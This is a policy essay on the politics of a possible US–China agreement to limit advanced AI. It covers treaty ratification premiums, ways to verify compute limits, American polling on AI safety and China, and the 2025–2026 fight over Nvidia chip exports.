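Doves can get treaties through the Senate, but Kreps and colleagues argue that they pay a "ratification premium", usually more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover. Their model explains why. Suppose a country devotes a share *m* of its resources to its military and its rival devotes a share *n*. A politician in the first country values the result at

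(1 − m) + g × m/(m + n).

The first part is the share of the country's resources left after military spending. The fraction is the country's share of whatever the two rivals are competing for, and *g* is how much the politician cares about that share, so hawks have a higher *g*. If both countries spend 25 percent of their resources on their militaries, a politician with a *g* of 1 would keep their country's spending there. A dove with a *g* of 0.64 would rather spend 15 percent, even if the rival stayed at 25 percent.

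Senators therefore have reason to worry that a dove would sign a treaty even knowing the rival would cheat, because the dove wanted the cuts anyway. They could similarly suspect a president who thought advanced AI was dangerous and wanted to slow it down whatever China did. Inspections would not remove this suspicion if senators lacked the expertise to judge them. As Senator Lawton Chiles said of SALT II, "It hurts your head," so "you look around for somebody you can trust."

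In the model, that somebody is a specialist who knows as much as the president about whether the rival will comply. A dove can win a hawkish specialist's endorsement by offering a concession in return. Other senators can learn from the endorsement even if they know about the concession, because the specialist would demand much more to support an unsafe treaty. A surprisingly small concession is therefore good evidence that the treaty is safe.

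Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of treaties. When President Nixon signed the SALT I agreements in 1972, he told an aide to reassure hawks that "the President is not being taken in". He also accepted the Joint Chiefs of Staff's demands for a new submarine and bomber, but his adviser Henry Kissinger later said the administration had intended to do this anyway. The Senate approved both agreements by 88 votes to 2.

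Carter needed the support of Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator whom colleagues respected on military matters, to get SALT II through the Senate. Nunn wanted the defence budget to grow by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while Carter had asked for 3 percent. Carter resisted for months, then announced an increase of about 4 percent. Two weeks later, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended the treaty's chances of ratification.

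The second pair is SORT and New START. Bush had to concede almost nothing to get SORT approved. Obama promised $80 billion to modernise America's nuclear weapons when he sent New START to the Senate. After Republicans gained seats in the 2010 elections, he raised this to about $85 billion over ten years. Jon Kyl, the Republican whose support he had sought most, opposed the treaty anyway, but another Republican, Bob Corker, endorsed it.

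Two pairs of treaties are too few to establish how large the premium usually is. Obama accepted that some modernisation was necessary, so not all of the $85 billion was the price of ratification. Russia had also invaded Georgia in 2008, which gave senators better reasons for doubt than they had under Bush. Kreps and colleagues concede that, in their model, a senator who distrusts the rival behaves the same way as one who only wants to deny the president a victory.

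A dovish president might win support for a limit on training large AI models by promising more money for military AI that the agreement did not cover. This premium could defeat part of the agreement's purpose, because China might then feel less safe and have more reason to cheat. Spending the money on better intelligence about Chinese data centres would be less provocative and would also improve verification.

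### Ways to check an AI agreement

An inspector would need to know where the powerful chips were and what they were computing. A chip registry would help locate the chips by recording who owned each one and where it was. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the related idea of tracking a chip's chain of custody, which could work even if developers spread their training over many small sites. A registry needs little new technology, but it would need chipmakers and buyers to cooperate, and it would start out incomplete because companies have already sold so many chips. It also would not show what each chip was computing.

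Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and compare the buildings with their plans, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants. Cameras, already standard in data centres, could then show whether anyone had moved the chips between visits. Governments could therefore start inspections sooner than any other check, if they agreed to them. The main weakness is that inspectors would miss undeclared sites, though the records of specialised equipment suppliers might reveal some of them.

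Monitoring large training runs would involve checking how chips are used. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have monitors measure a data centre's power use, heat and network traffic. Equipment for this exists, and cloud companies already collect some information about their customers' work. But these measurements give only clues. Monitors might notice that a centre was unusually busy and question an unlikely explanation, such as a billion dollars' worth of weather simulations. They could not tell from the measurements what a model could do, and the measurements would be less useful for training spread over many sites.

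Checks built into the hardware could be more precise. For example, a chip might keep a secure record of its use so that inspectors could confirm it was not used in a forbidden training run. These checks are the least ready of the four. The draft treaty assigns an international technical body to develop better methods, and requires owners to switch off any chips whose use the body cannot adequately verify. The shutdown rule would make the agreement enforceable sooner, but owners might have to stop harmless work.

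Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concede that many ideal verification methods are not yet feasible, but argue that more access, such as physical inspections, can often replace them. Wan and colleagues think deep access to AI systems would be much harder to arrange and justify than reporting requirements, and expect oversight to remain selective. Both could be right, since Scher and Thiergart are describing what governments could do with enough political will. If so, a president who wanted strong verification as cover would first need much of the political support that it is supposed to provide.

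The checks also differ in how much political cover they would give. Voters can picture an inspector counting chips, but they would have to take an expert's word that a chip's record was secure. A president might therefore get more credit for inspections than for a hardware check that revealed more.

### Spies, standards of proof and caught cheats

An inspector who can see enough to confirm compliance may also see things a country has good reason to hide. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections of its weapons programmes even when it had no forbidden weapons, because it thought the inspections threatened its security. AI data centres hold trade secrets and perhaps military work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* therefore suggests inspecting only the largest centres, and perhaps only randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone had tampered with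 remote monitoring equipment. That would protect more secrets, but verification would depend more on the monitoring equipment to detect violations.

Inspections would presumably have to be mutual, so an opponent could accuse the president of letting Chinese spies into American data centres. The accusation would hurt even if China kept every promise. An agreement without inspections would avoid that particular attack.

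Opponents can also raise the standard of proof until no agreement meets it. Suppose inspectors had a 20 percent chance of finding a secret training project in any month, and the project needed a year to produce anything dangerous. A critic could truthfully say that inspectors would miss it in a given month four times out of five. But if each month's chance were independent, they would find it within the year about 93 percent of the time. Scientific American's *Getting Out of the Starting Block* proposes a more reasonable standard for nuclear weapons, that verification should deter militarily significant cheating. That standard is harder to apply to AI, because experts disagree about how large a breach would matter.

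Supporters exaggerate too. *Politics of verification* describes how they claimed that cheating was practically impossible because American satellites could read Soviet licence plates, while opponents produced long lists of Soviet violations. The public could not easily tell who was right because nearly all the evidence was secret.

Better detection can even make a president less willing to cooperate. The president in the earlier example thinks China is 70 percent likely to comply. If half of all betrayals would stay hidden, the expected blame for misplaced trust is 45 units and the president's threshold is 0.68, so the president signs. Inspections that always discover cheating, early enough to reduce the harm from 60 to 30, would make the agreement much safer for the country. But if they neither deter China nor earn the president any credit, the expected blame rises to 90 and the threshold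 to 0.71, so the president refuses.

Presidents might respond by keeping suspected breaches quiet. The United States and the Soviet Union had a private forum for complaints, the Standing Consultative Commission, and the Senate's intelligence committee found that American pressure there had stopped the Soviet Union from expanding its concealment efforts. But privacy also creates suspicion. In *The Suppression by the U.S. Government of Information Concerning Soviet SALT Violations*, Garn (1979), a Republican senator on that committee, accused the government of hiding evidence. The committee itself had found that officials withheld some intelligence about possible SALT I violations from colleagues who needed it. A president who handled a Chinese breach privately might settle it sooner, but would face a worse scandal if the news leaked.

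Some disputes would be over loopholes rather than clear breaches. Under SALT I, the Soviet Union fitted a much larger missile into slightly enlarged silos, evading a safeguard that American negotiators thought they had secured. Voters might see little difference between a rival that broke an AI agreement and one that exploited loose wording, and could blame the president for either.

### Whether verification wins public support

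Experiments offer only indirect evidence on whether checks make voters more willing to accept an agreement. In January 2022, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about the Iran deal before and after they read arguments on both sides. About a quarter of them read arguments about trust, including one that the deal relied on unprecedented inspections, which had confirmed Iran's compliance. Support in this group fell by 7 percentage points, mostly because people became unsure. But 10 percent of those who had opposed the deal now supported it, a larger share than among opponents who read arguments about security or alliances. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of inspections, because everyone in the group also read an argument against trusting the deal. It may show only that mentioning cheating makes supporters nervous, even when inspectors have found none.

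Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between imaginary plans for regulating AI. The plans differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. None of the plans mentioned verification, so the survey may have missed Americans who would support international rules if inspectors could enforce them.

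Researchers could test this by describing the same AI agreement with China to two groups and adding inspections to only one version. To test for political cover, they would then tell both groups that China had cheated, with the same harm to the United States, and ask what they thought of the president. The group told about inspections might judge the president less harshly for having taken precautions, or more harshly if they thought a president who needed inspectors should never have trusted China.

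## What American voters say about AI and China

Most opinion polls are simpler than these experiments. Pollsters describe a policy, or two competing ones, and ask people what they prefer. Polls from 2025 and 2026 suggest that most Americans would accept slower AI development for the sake of safety. Many of the same people want the United States to stay ahead of China, and few trust China.

### Safety or the lead

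*Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz, 2026) describes two surveys by the polling company Change Research. In April 2026, the company asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and a better chance of keeping America's lead over China, and most chose the rules. Support was lower among Republicans than Democrats, but more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, even if it reduced America's chance of keeping its lead. Swartz gives no percentages, so the overall majority may have been narrow. In March 2025, most of the 2,299 voters surveyed also preferred stricter rules, even if these made American companies less competitive. Yet most also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's AI development.

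Voters' wishes about AI safety and the lead over China conflict only if the United States restrains itself alone. An agreement that slowed both countries could satisfy all of these wishes if China complied. Polls that make people choose between safety and the lead measure support for regulation at home, but they provide little evidence about support for such an agreement.

Support for caution depends on which drawbacks the poll question mentions. In September 2026, 86 percent of adults supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Offered four options for the pace of development, 30 percent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. The question about standards did not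 mention a rival who might gain from the delay. In a Politico poll the same month, 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk, as Goddard (2026) reports in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*.

*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll of registered voters in which 8 in 10 favoured a careful approach that would manage AI's risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The poll probably overstates opposition to racing, because few people like to reject an option described as careful.

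Americans are lukewarm about leading the world in AI when pollsters ask about that by itself. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28. Asked how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 43 percent said extremely or very important, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too or not at all important. Fifty-four percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats said extremely or very important, as did 56 percent of people aged 65 or over and 26 percent of those under 30.

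The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found a similar ranking when they polled 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026. About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In the same poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

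### Who voters think is ahead

Many voters think China is ahead of the United States in AI, a view experts would reject. In Pew's survey, 36 percent thought China was more advanced in developing AI, and only 12 percent thought the United States was. 18 percent thought the two were about equal, and 33 percent were not sure. In 1960, many Americans similarly believed, wrongly, that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles.

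The belief may be shallow, though. YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), a survey of 1,068 adult citizens from May 18 to 22, asked about each country's AI research separately. For both countries, 48 percent rated it better than average or the best in the world. China's large advantage appears only when people have to compare the two directly, and perhaps reflects how often they hear politicians and companies warn about China.

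Still, voters' beliefs about which country is ahead would affect how they saw an agreement. A president might defend a mutual limit as a way to preserve America's lead, but only about one voter in eight thinks America is ahead. Those who think China is ahead could see the same limit as preventing America from catching up, or as stopping China from extending its lead.

### Questions that come close to an agreement

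None of these polls included a question about a mutual pause with China or any other agreement between the two countries to restrain AI. The closest question is in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11. The pollsters asked about shared safety standards for the most advanced AI, "similar to international agreements on nuclear technology or aviation safety". They gave supporters' argument that coordinating with allies would make standards more effective, and opponents' argument that progress would slow "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". Of the respondents, 55 percent were in favour and 26 percent against.

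That question mentions China only as a country outside the agreement, so support for a deal that includes China could be higher or lower than 55 percent. Some of the 26 percent might have accepted standards that also bound China, while some of the 55 percent may have been thinking of countries like Britain or Japan and would have rejected a deal with China.

The same survey shows how far an answer can move when the alternative changes:

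| Position, and the alternative offered | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Temporary ban on more powerful AI**, against no regulation | 63% | 73% | 56% | 60% |
| **The same ban**, against required safety measures | 21% | 26% | 18% | 19% |
| **Safety review before release**, against helping companies develop AI quickly | 69% | 74% | 62% | 70% |
| **Keeping AI from enemies and keeping America's advantage**, against freedom to innovate | 71% | 77% | 74% | 63% |
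| **Shared international standards**, support or oppose | 55% | 55% | 49% | 60% |

Support for the ban fell by 42 points when respondents could choose safety measures instead. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) therefore interprets the 63 percent as a rejection of the unregulated option more than a call for a ban. Polls on pausing AI warrant the same caution. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67 percent of 1,509 adults favoured a pause on systems that could "outperform humans at most tasks" until stronger regulations were in place. The question offered no milder alternative and did not mention China. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds favoured an immediate pause until developers had proved their systems safe.

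Democrats and Republicans differed by six points on shared standards, a gap that chance alone could easily produce because the survey included only about 350 people from each party. Chance does not explain the 20-point gap in Pew's larger survey on how much the lead matters. EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds* reports that a Brookings survey from December 2026 also found a party difference, with Democrats favouring cooperation with China and Republicans wanting the United States to keep its advantage. Americans of both parties wanted to avoid a military conflict. A Republican president who signed an AI agreement would have to persuade more sceptical supporters than a Democrat would, but would also have the hawk's advantage that appeared in the 2017 experiment on the Arctic.

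Distrust of China may be the largest obstacle to an international agreement to limit AI. In an older survey, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked whether people trusted the Chinese Communist Party to comply with such agreements. It found that 74 percent did not, including 82 percent of Republicans and 66 percent of Democrats. The pollsters also found that 66 percent preferred policies that limited rapid AI development in the United States, while 19 percent preferred rapid development. After respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 50 percent still preferred limits and 33 percent preferred rapid development. Respondents heard no counterargument to this warning, so the shift is probably larger than a balanced debate would cause.

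Someone who distrusts China could reasonably support an agreement that includes inspections, much as many senators who distrusted the Soviet Union voted for the INF Treaty. Despite distrust of China, more Americans in the YouGov survey wanted a closer relationship with the country (35 percent) than a more distant one (15 percent). A June 2025 survey for the Committee of 100, a civic group, found fairly broad support for cooperation on diplomatic issues, according to The Star's *US-China cooperation backed by most Americans, new national survey reveals* (2026). Even among those American Compass classed as "China Hawks" in its chip poll, more wanted closer economic cooperation than further separation.

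Americans are warier of selling sensitive technology to China than of trading with it in general. *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (Montanaro, 2026) reports a March 2026 poll of 1,025 adults by NPR, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and Ipsos. A majority saw China as a rival (37 percent) or an adversary (21 percent). Although 62 percent opposed a significant cut in trade, 7 in 10 wanted to ban American companies from selling China sensitive high-tech products. YouGov found that 39 percent thought American companies should share medical research with Chinese ones, but only 10 percent thought they should share AI research. Joint testing of AI models for dangerous abilities would involve some sharing, so a president would have to explain what the Chinese testers would and would not see.

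Opinion of China itself may have hardened since then. The share of respondents who called China unfriendly or an enemy rose from 54 percent in May to 60 percent by late November, according to YouGov's *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026).

### Why support for a policy is not protection from blame

All these people gave their opinions before anything had gone wrong. The claim about blame is about how voters treat a leader after something does go wrong, and a policy that was popular in advance can still ruin the president who adopted it.

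A president could lose more approval by signing an AI agreement with China than by refusing, even if most voters favour it. Suppose 60 of 100 voters favour the agreement. If the president signs it and China complies, 20 of the 40 opponents disapprove of the president. If China cheats, all 40 opponents disapprove, along with 20 supporters who now feel foolish. If the president refuses to sign, 25 of the 60 supporters care enough to disapprove. With a 70 percent chance that China complies, the president should expect 32 disapproving voters after signing (0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 60) and 25 after refusing. Signing would be politically safer only if China were more than 87.5 percent likely to comply. These figures are invented, but the polls don't rule them out, because pollsters have measured only how many voters favour an agreement.

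How many voters would punish a refusal also matters, and there is some reason to think few would. In the NPR poll, only 42 percent of respondents followed news about relations with China at least somewhat closely. Voters who dislike the race also lack an obvious party to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent thought neither could do a good job.

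President Trump has opposed slowing AI down because he thinks China would gain, though 64 percent of adults think AI is developing too fast and 67 percent disapprove of his handling of AI. Many of the 67 percent presumably disapprove of him on most subjects, so that figure is a poor measure of how much support the AI race has lost him.

### Whether politicians misread voters

Leaders respond to the blame they expect, which may be more than voters would assign. Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo tested whether such expectations matter by giving members of Israel's parliament a hypothetical crisis and varying what they read about public opinion. The members were more willing to use force when they read that the public favoured it, and they thought that defying the public would be very damaging politically.

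Politicians often misjudge public opinion. In 2012 and 2014, David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked thousands of American state politicians what their constituents thought about issues such as same-sex marriage and gun control. Politicians of both parties, especially Republicans, greatly overestimated support for conservative policies. Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues later found a similar error in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. Broockman and Skovron suggest that American politicians may have erred partly because Republican citizens were especially likely to contact their representatives. On AI, a member of Congress probably hears more from companies that want to beat China than from voters who want those companies to slow down.

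But most of this research is about domestic policy, and conservative is not the same as hawkish. *Misreading the Public*, an earlier book on foreign policy by Steven Kull and I. M. Destler, found that American policymakers in the 1990s thought the public wanted to withdraw from the world, when most people wanted to stay involved and share the burden with other countries. A summer 2025 survey of 1,202 adults by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025), which Kull directs, found that majorities in both parties supported an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Policymakers who assume that voters dislike all treaties on military AI would be making much the same mistake.

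Advisers may not correct a president's misreading of public opinion. Alexander Furnas and Timothy LaPira studied unelected members of the political elite, including lobbyists and civil servants, and found that they tended to think the public agreed with them. An aide who made this mistake would tell the president that voters want to beat China if the aide was a hawk, or that they want to slow down if the aide was a dove. In an administration full of hawks, the error would favor racing.

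Politicians who expect voters to be more hawkish than today's polls suggest may be making a sound forecast of opinion after a hostile campaign, rather than misreading the polls. Support for limits fell by 16 points in the New Majority survey after a single warning about China, and a president who signed an agreement would face such warnings for years.

The fear affects policy even if it is exaggerated. The president in the running example needs China to be 75 percent likely to comply. If voters would inflict only 60 units of blame for misplaced trust, rather than the 90 the president expects, the right threshold would be about 71 percent. A president who thought China was 73 percent likely to comply would then refuse the deal because of misjudging American voters. The president also wouldn't discover the mistake, since refusing the deal leaves voters with no betrayal to react to.

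An experiment could measure both the blame and the mistake by adding a first step to the survey proposed earlier, in which people read one of three stories about a president's answer to a Chinese offer. Researchers would ask people whether they supported the agreement, then a week or two later randomly assign the same people to the three stories. With the first answers, researchers could see whether people who had wanted the agreement disapproved of the president for signing it. Researchers would need about 610 people per story for an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference in approval, and twice as many to look at Democrats and Republicans separately. Some versions should include an attack by an opposing politician, because a real president would face one.

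The researchers would also ask members of Congress, their staff and former White House officials to predict the results. If the officials expected voters to punish misplaced trust much more harshly than voters actually did, publishing the results might make some of them less afraid of an agreement. If their predictions were accurate, better polling would not help, and a president would need political cover.

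## Chip exports to China and the politics of looking soft

President Trump took a softer line on selling AI chips to China than most voters wanted. Developers need huge numbers of advanced chips to train the best AI models, and one American company, Nvidia, dominates the market. President Biden restricted sales to China in 2022, and Trump later relaxed the limits. If leaders feared looking naive above all else, Trump would presumably have left the limits alone.

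### From the 2022 controls to the rule of November 2026

The main steps in this table come from ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026):

| Date | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| **October 2022** | Biden requires licences to send certain advanced chips to China | Tighter |
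| **April 2025** | Trump halts AI chip exports to China, including the H20, which Nvidia had designed to meet the limits | Tighter |
| **July 2025** | Trump lets Nvidia resume H20 sales | Looser |
| **December 2025** | Trump says approved Chinese customers may buy the stronger H200, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States | Looser |
| **January 2026** | The Commerce Department begins to judge applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case | Looser |
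| **November 2026** | Foreign data centres need a licence to use advanced chips if they provide significant computing power to Chinese companies | Tighter |

Biden also extended the limits in 2023. In his last days in office, he issued a rule restricting chip exports to much of the world. Trump's administration dropped that rule in May 2025.

According to Transformer, Biden's officials acted partly because they feared that China would be the first to build AI powerful enough to give it a decisive strategic advantage. In 2021, a government commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Nvidia called export controls "misguided", and a trade group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft opposed stronger ones.

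Several of Trump's advisers doubted that such powerful AI was close. If they were right, denying China chips mattered less, and the United States could win by getting the rest of the world to use its technology. Trump also wanted good relations with Beijing, and had discussed chip purchases with Xi Jinping at a summit a few weeks before the H200 decision.

The H200 is one of Nvidia's more powerful chips, though not its most advanced. By May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). That was about a quarter of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military.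 Not every approval led to a sale. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the third quarter of 2026, then said in November that it had stopped shipping them.

The November rule dealt with remote access. Chinese companies could not buy Nvidia's best chips, but they could rent time on them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of smuggling. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said that nobody should be able to get around the existing limits through a third country, and that the Treasury and the National Security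 Council had written the rule. A few days later, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that older chips needed no further restrictions, so the permission to sell H200s remained in place.

### Critics in both parties

Many members of Congress thought the controls were too weak. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes a bill on remote access, introduced by the Republican Michael Lawler in 2025 and passed by the House, and three others that were before the Senate. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review licences to sell advanced AI chips to China, the Chip Security Act would have the government track chips to prevent smuggling, and the MATCH Act would press allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to adopt American limits on exports to Chinese chipmakers. Jim Banks, a Republican senator, got the AI Overwatch Act into the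 Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on AI a month earlier, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that "millions more American chips are sent to China" (IANS, *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing*, 2026). Her figure was closer to the number of H200s and similar chips that companies had asked to sell than to the number the government had approved. Banks said that whichever country led in AI would "command the high ground in military power" (Quaggin, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, 2026). Both senators could attack China and Trump's policy at the same time, which made the issue unusually easy for both parties.

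Some Republicans at the hearing worried instead that excessive restrictions on American companies would help their Chinese competitors. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, had argued that letting Chinese AI run on American chips was better than giving China a reason to build its own. He defined winning the race as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wants tighter controls, warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first.

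Both camps argued from the fear of losing to China, and a president could look naive for wrongly selling chips or for wrongly refusing to. Selling chips that China's military then uses is something like the error of misplaced trust. The error is closer to misplaced suspicion if the United States withholds chips that would only have run shopping websites and China builds a rival industry as a result.

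Both predictions might also come true, since American chips could help China now while limits on them speed up its own chipmaking. The choice then depends on how soon China could make good chips in large numbers with and without American supplies. Loss aversion cannot settle the choice, because one camp fears losing America's lead in AI and the other fears losing America's place in the Chinese market.

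Misplaced suspicion is also easier to see with chip exports than in most arms races, because Nvidia can count the sales it loses to export controls and complain to the president about them. If a president turned down an AI restraint agreement, no company would have similar losses to point to.

### What voters thought of the sales

American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank that campaigns to ban all sales of advanced AI chips to China, had YouGov survey 1,000 registered voters in early May. Fifty-eight percent wanted to ban all AI chip sales to China, 33 percent would sell only less advanced chips, and 9 percent would sell the most advanced ones. Trump's policy was closest to the middle option, which was least popular in his own party. Sixty-seven percent of Republicans wanted a complete ban, compared with 50 percent of Democrats.

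The wording probably favoured a ban. Respondents read that sales would help American companies lead the Chinese market, but also that China would never let an American company control that market. The case for a ban came with no similar rebuttal. Even so, a 25-point gap between the two most popular options is too large to attribute confidently to the wording.

Among those who wanted a complete ban, 44 percent thought the best argument was that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian government. Fewer than a fifth chose the argument that America is in a race and needs the biggest possible lead. Politicians who assume these voters want to race may therefore be misreading them.

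As in the NPR poll, this wariness did not extend to trade in general. Two-thirds of respondents wanted Trump to seek a deal with Xi to increase economic cooperation. But 70 percent agreed that the Communist Party controls both China's companies and its military, so that helping one can help the other. People who believe this will see little difference between selling chips to Alibaba and selling them to the Chinese military.

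### What loosening the controls cost Trump

For most of a year, Trump faced only modest political backlash. He got hostile questions from Congress and an unwelcome addition to the defence bill, but many Republicans held back. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, said at the June hearing that China must not gain an edge in AI. But he did not signal support for the chip bills until December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

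American authorities were investigating whether Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, had diverted Nvidia chips to China.

Huang told the Banking Committee on December 3 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that his company had obeyed the export rules (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee also authorised a subpoena for Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he refused to testify. Scott said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren asked how Huang had put profits ahead of national security and "why our government let him do that".

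Other Republicans went further. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Trump's Nvidia defense has his GOP allies privately fearing impeachment* that Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused the administration of taking part in a criminal conspiracy. Some of Trump's closest allies said privately that Republicans might support impeaching him if he had knowingly sacrificed national security for Nvidia's business.

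The public disliked his intervention too. In late November, 60 percent of Americans disapproved of Trump's part in reinstating Huang and 19 percent approved, according to YouGov's *Americans are about twice as likely to say reinstating Jensen Huang was* (2026). Rasmussen Reports' *Nvidia Scandal* found a smaller gap among likely voters, with 48 percent considering the administration's intervention unjustified and 32 percent considering it justified.

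The anger came when Trump's trust seemed misplaced, as the claim about blame predicts. But it is hard to tell how much the anger was about his decision to sell chips. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, before he returned to office, and smuggled chips are not the ones he allowed Nvidia to sell. Both polls asked about Huang's job rather than export policy. YouGov's *Trump approval, summit in China, outages, measles, Grand Theft Auto, Thanksgiving* (2026) found Trump's net approval at a new low, but the survey ran from November 20 to 23, and Nvidia did not announce Huang's return until the 23rd. Republicans had also just lost the midterm elections badly, which gave them other reasons to distance themselves from the president.

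The scandal may have changed policy. The rule on remote access came out within days of Huang's resignation, as Trump was leaving for Asia to meet Xi. Officials had probably been working on it for some time, since lawyers had expected parts of it, so the scandal may have affected its timing more than its content. Either way, Trump tightened one part of the controls when he was most exposed to blame, and left his original concession in place.

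### Why he did it anyway

Trump had less to fear from voters than most presidents because he could not run again. He also had a reputation as a hawk, and in the Arctic experiment such a reputation reduced but did not remove the penalty for conciliation. He expected benefits in return, including a share of the proceeds and calmer relations with China. When Bessent complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed, Trump suggested that Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If he was right, at least one senior official worried more about angering China than about looking soft on it.

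Trump's record rules out the strongest version of the blame claim, in which fear of looking naive always decides a leader's choice. It fits a weaker version, in which presidents have this fear but sometimes accept the risk of looking naive. It also fits the possibility that Trump thought the sales would do little harm. An adviser who doubts that powerful AI is near will see less harm in misplaced trust. That lowers the trust threshold, so the president can reasonably take the risk with a lower chance that the trust is justified.

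An AI restraint agreement would be a different kind of concession from chip sales. The sales bring in money, speed up Chinese AI, and do not depend on any promise by China to limit AI that it could break. An agreement would slow development in both countries. Someone can therefore consistently oppose the sales and support an agreement. Warren told the December hearing that she wanted to rein in the "unlimited development" of AI, and in the same statement attacked chip sales to China. A president who signed a limit on AI while holding back the chips would be harder to accuse of arming a rival, but would not have Nvidia's help.

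### Companies and the race argument

Commercial interests may explain Trump's policy better than psychology or public opinion. Nvidia wanted to sell chips to China and got permission, although most voters opposed the sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the official in charge of export controls pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. House Republicans said the same official had sent Nvidia draft rules.

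Companies have also used the race with China as an argument against regulation at home. Transformer traces this to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. In 2024, California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year, a group with funding from Meta ran advertisements making a similar argument against state regulation.

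Competition with China can be used to justify almost any request. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. Defence companies made the same case for military spending and won large contracts. In 2017, Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had started a huge project to build AI with general human abilities, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

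In 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched a political fund to influence elections, partly to oppose policies that would help China gain superiority in AI. The fund raised over $100 million, which shows how much its donors care but is weak evidence of how many votes in Congress the money has changed.

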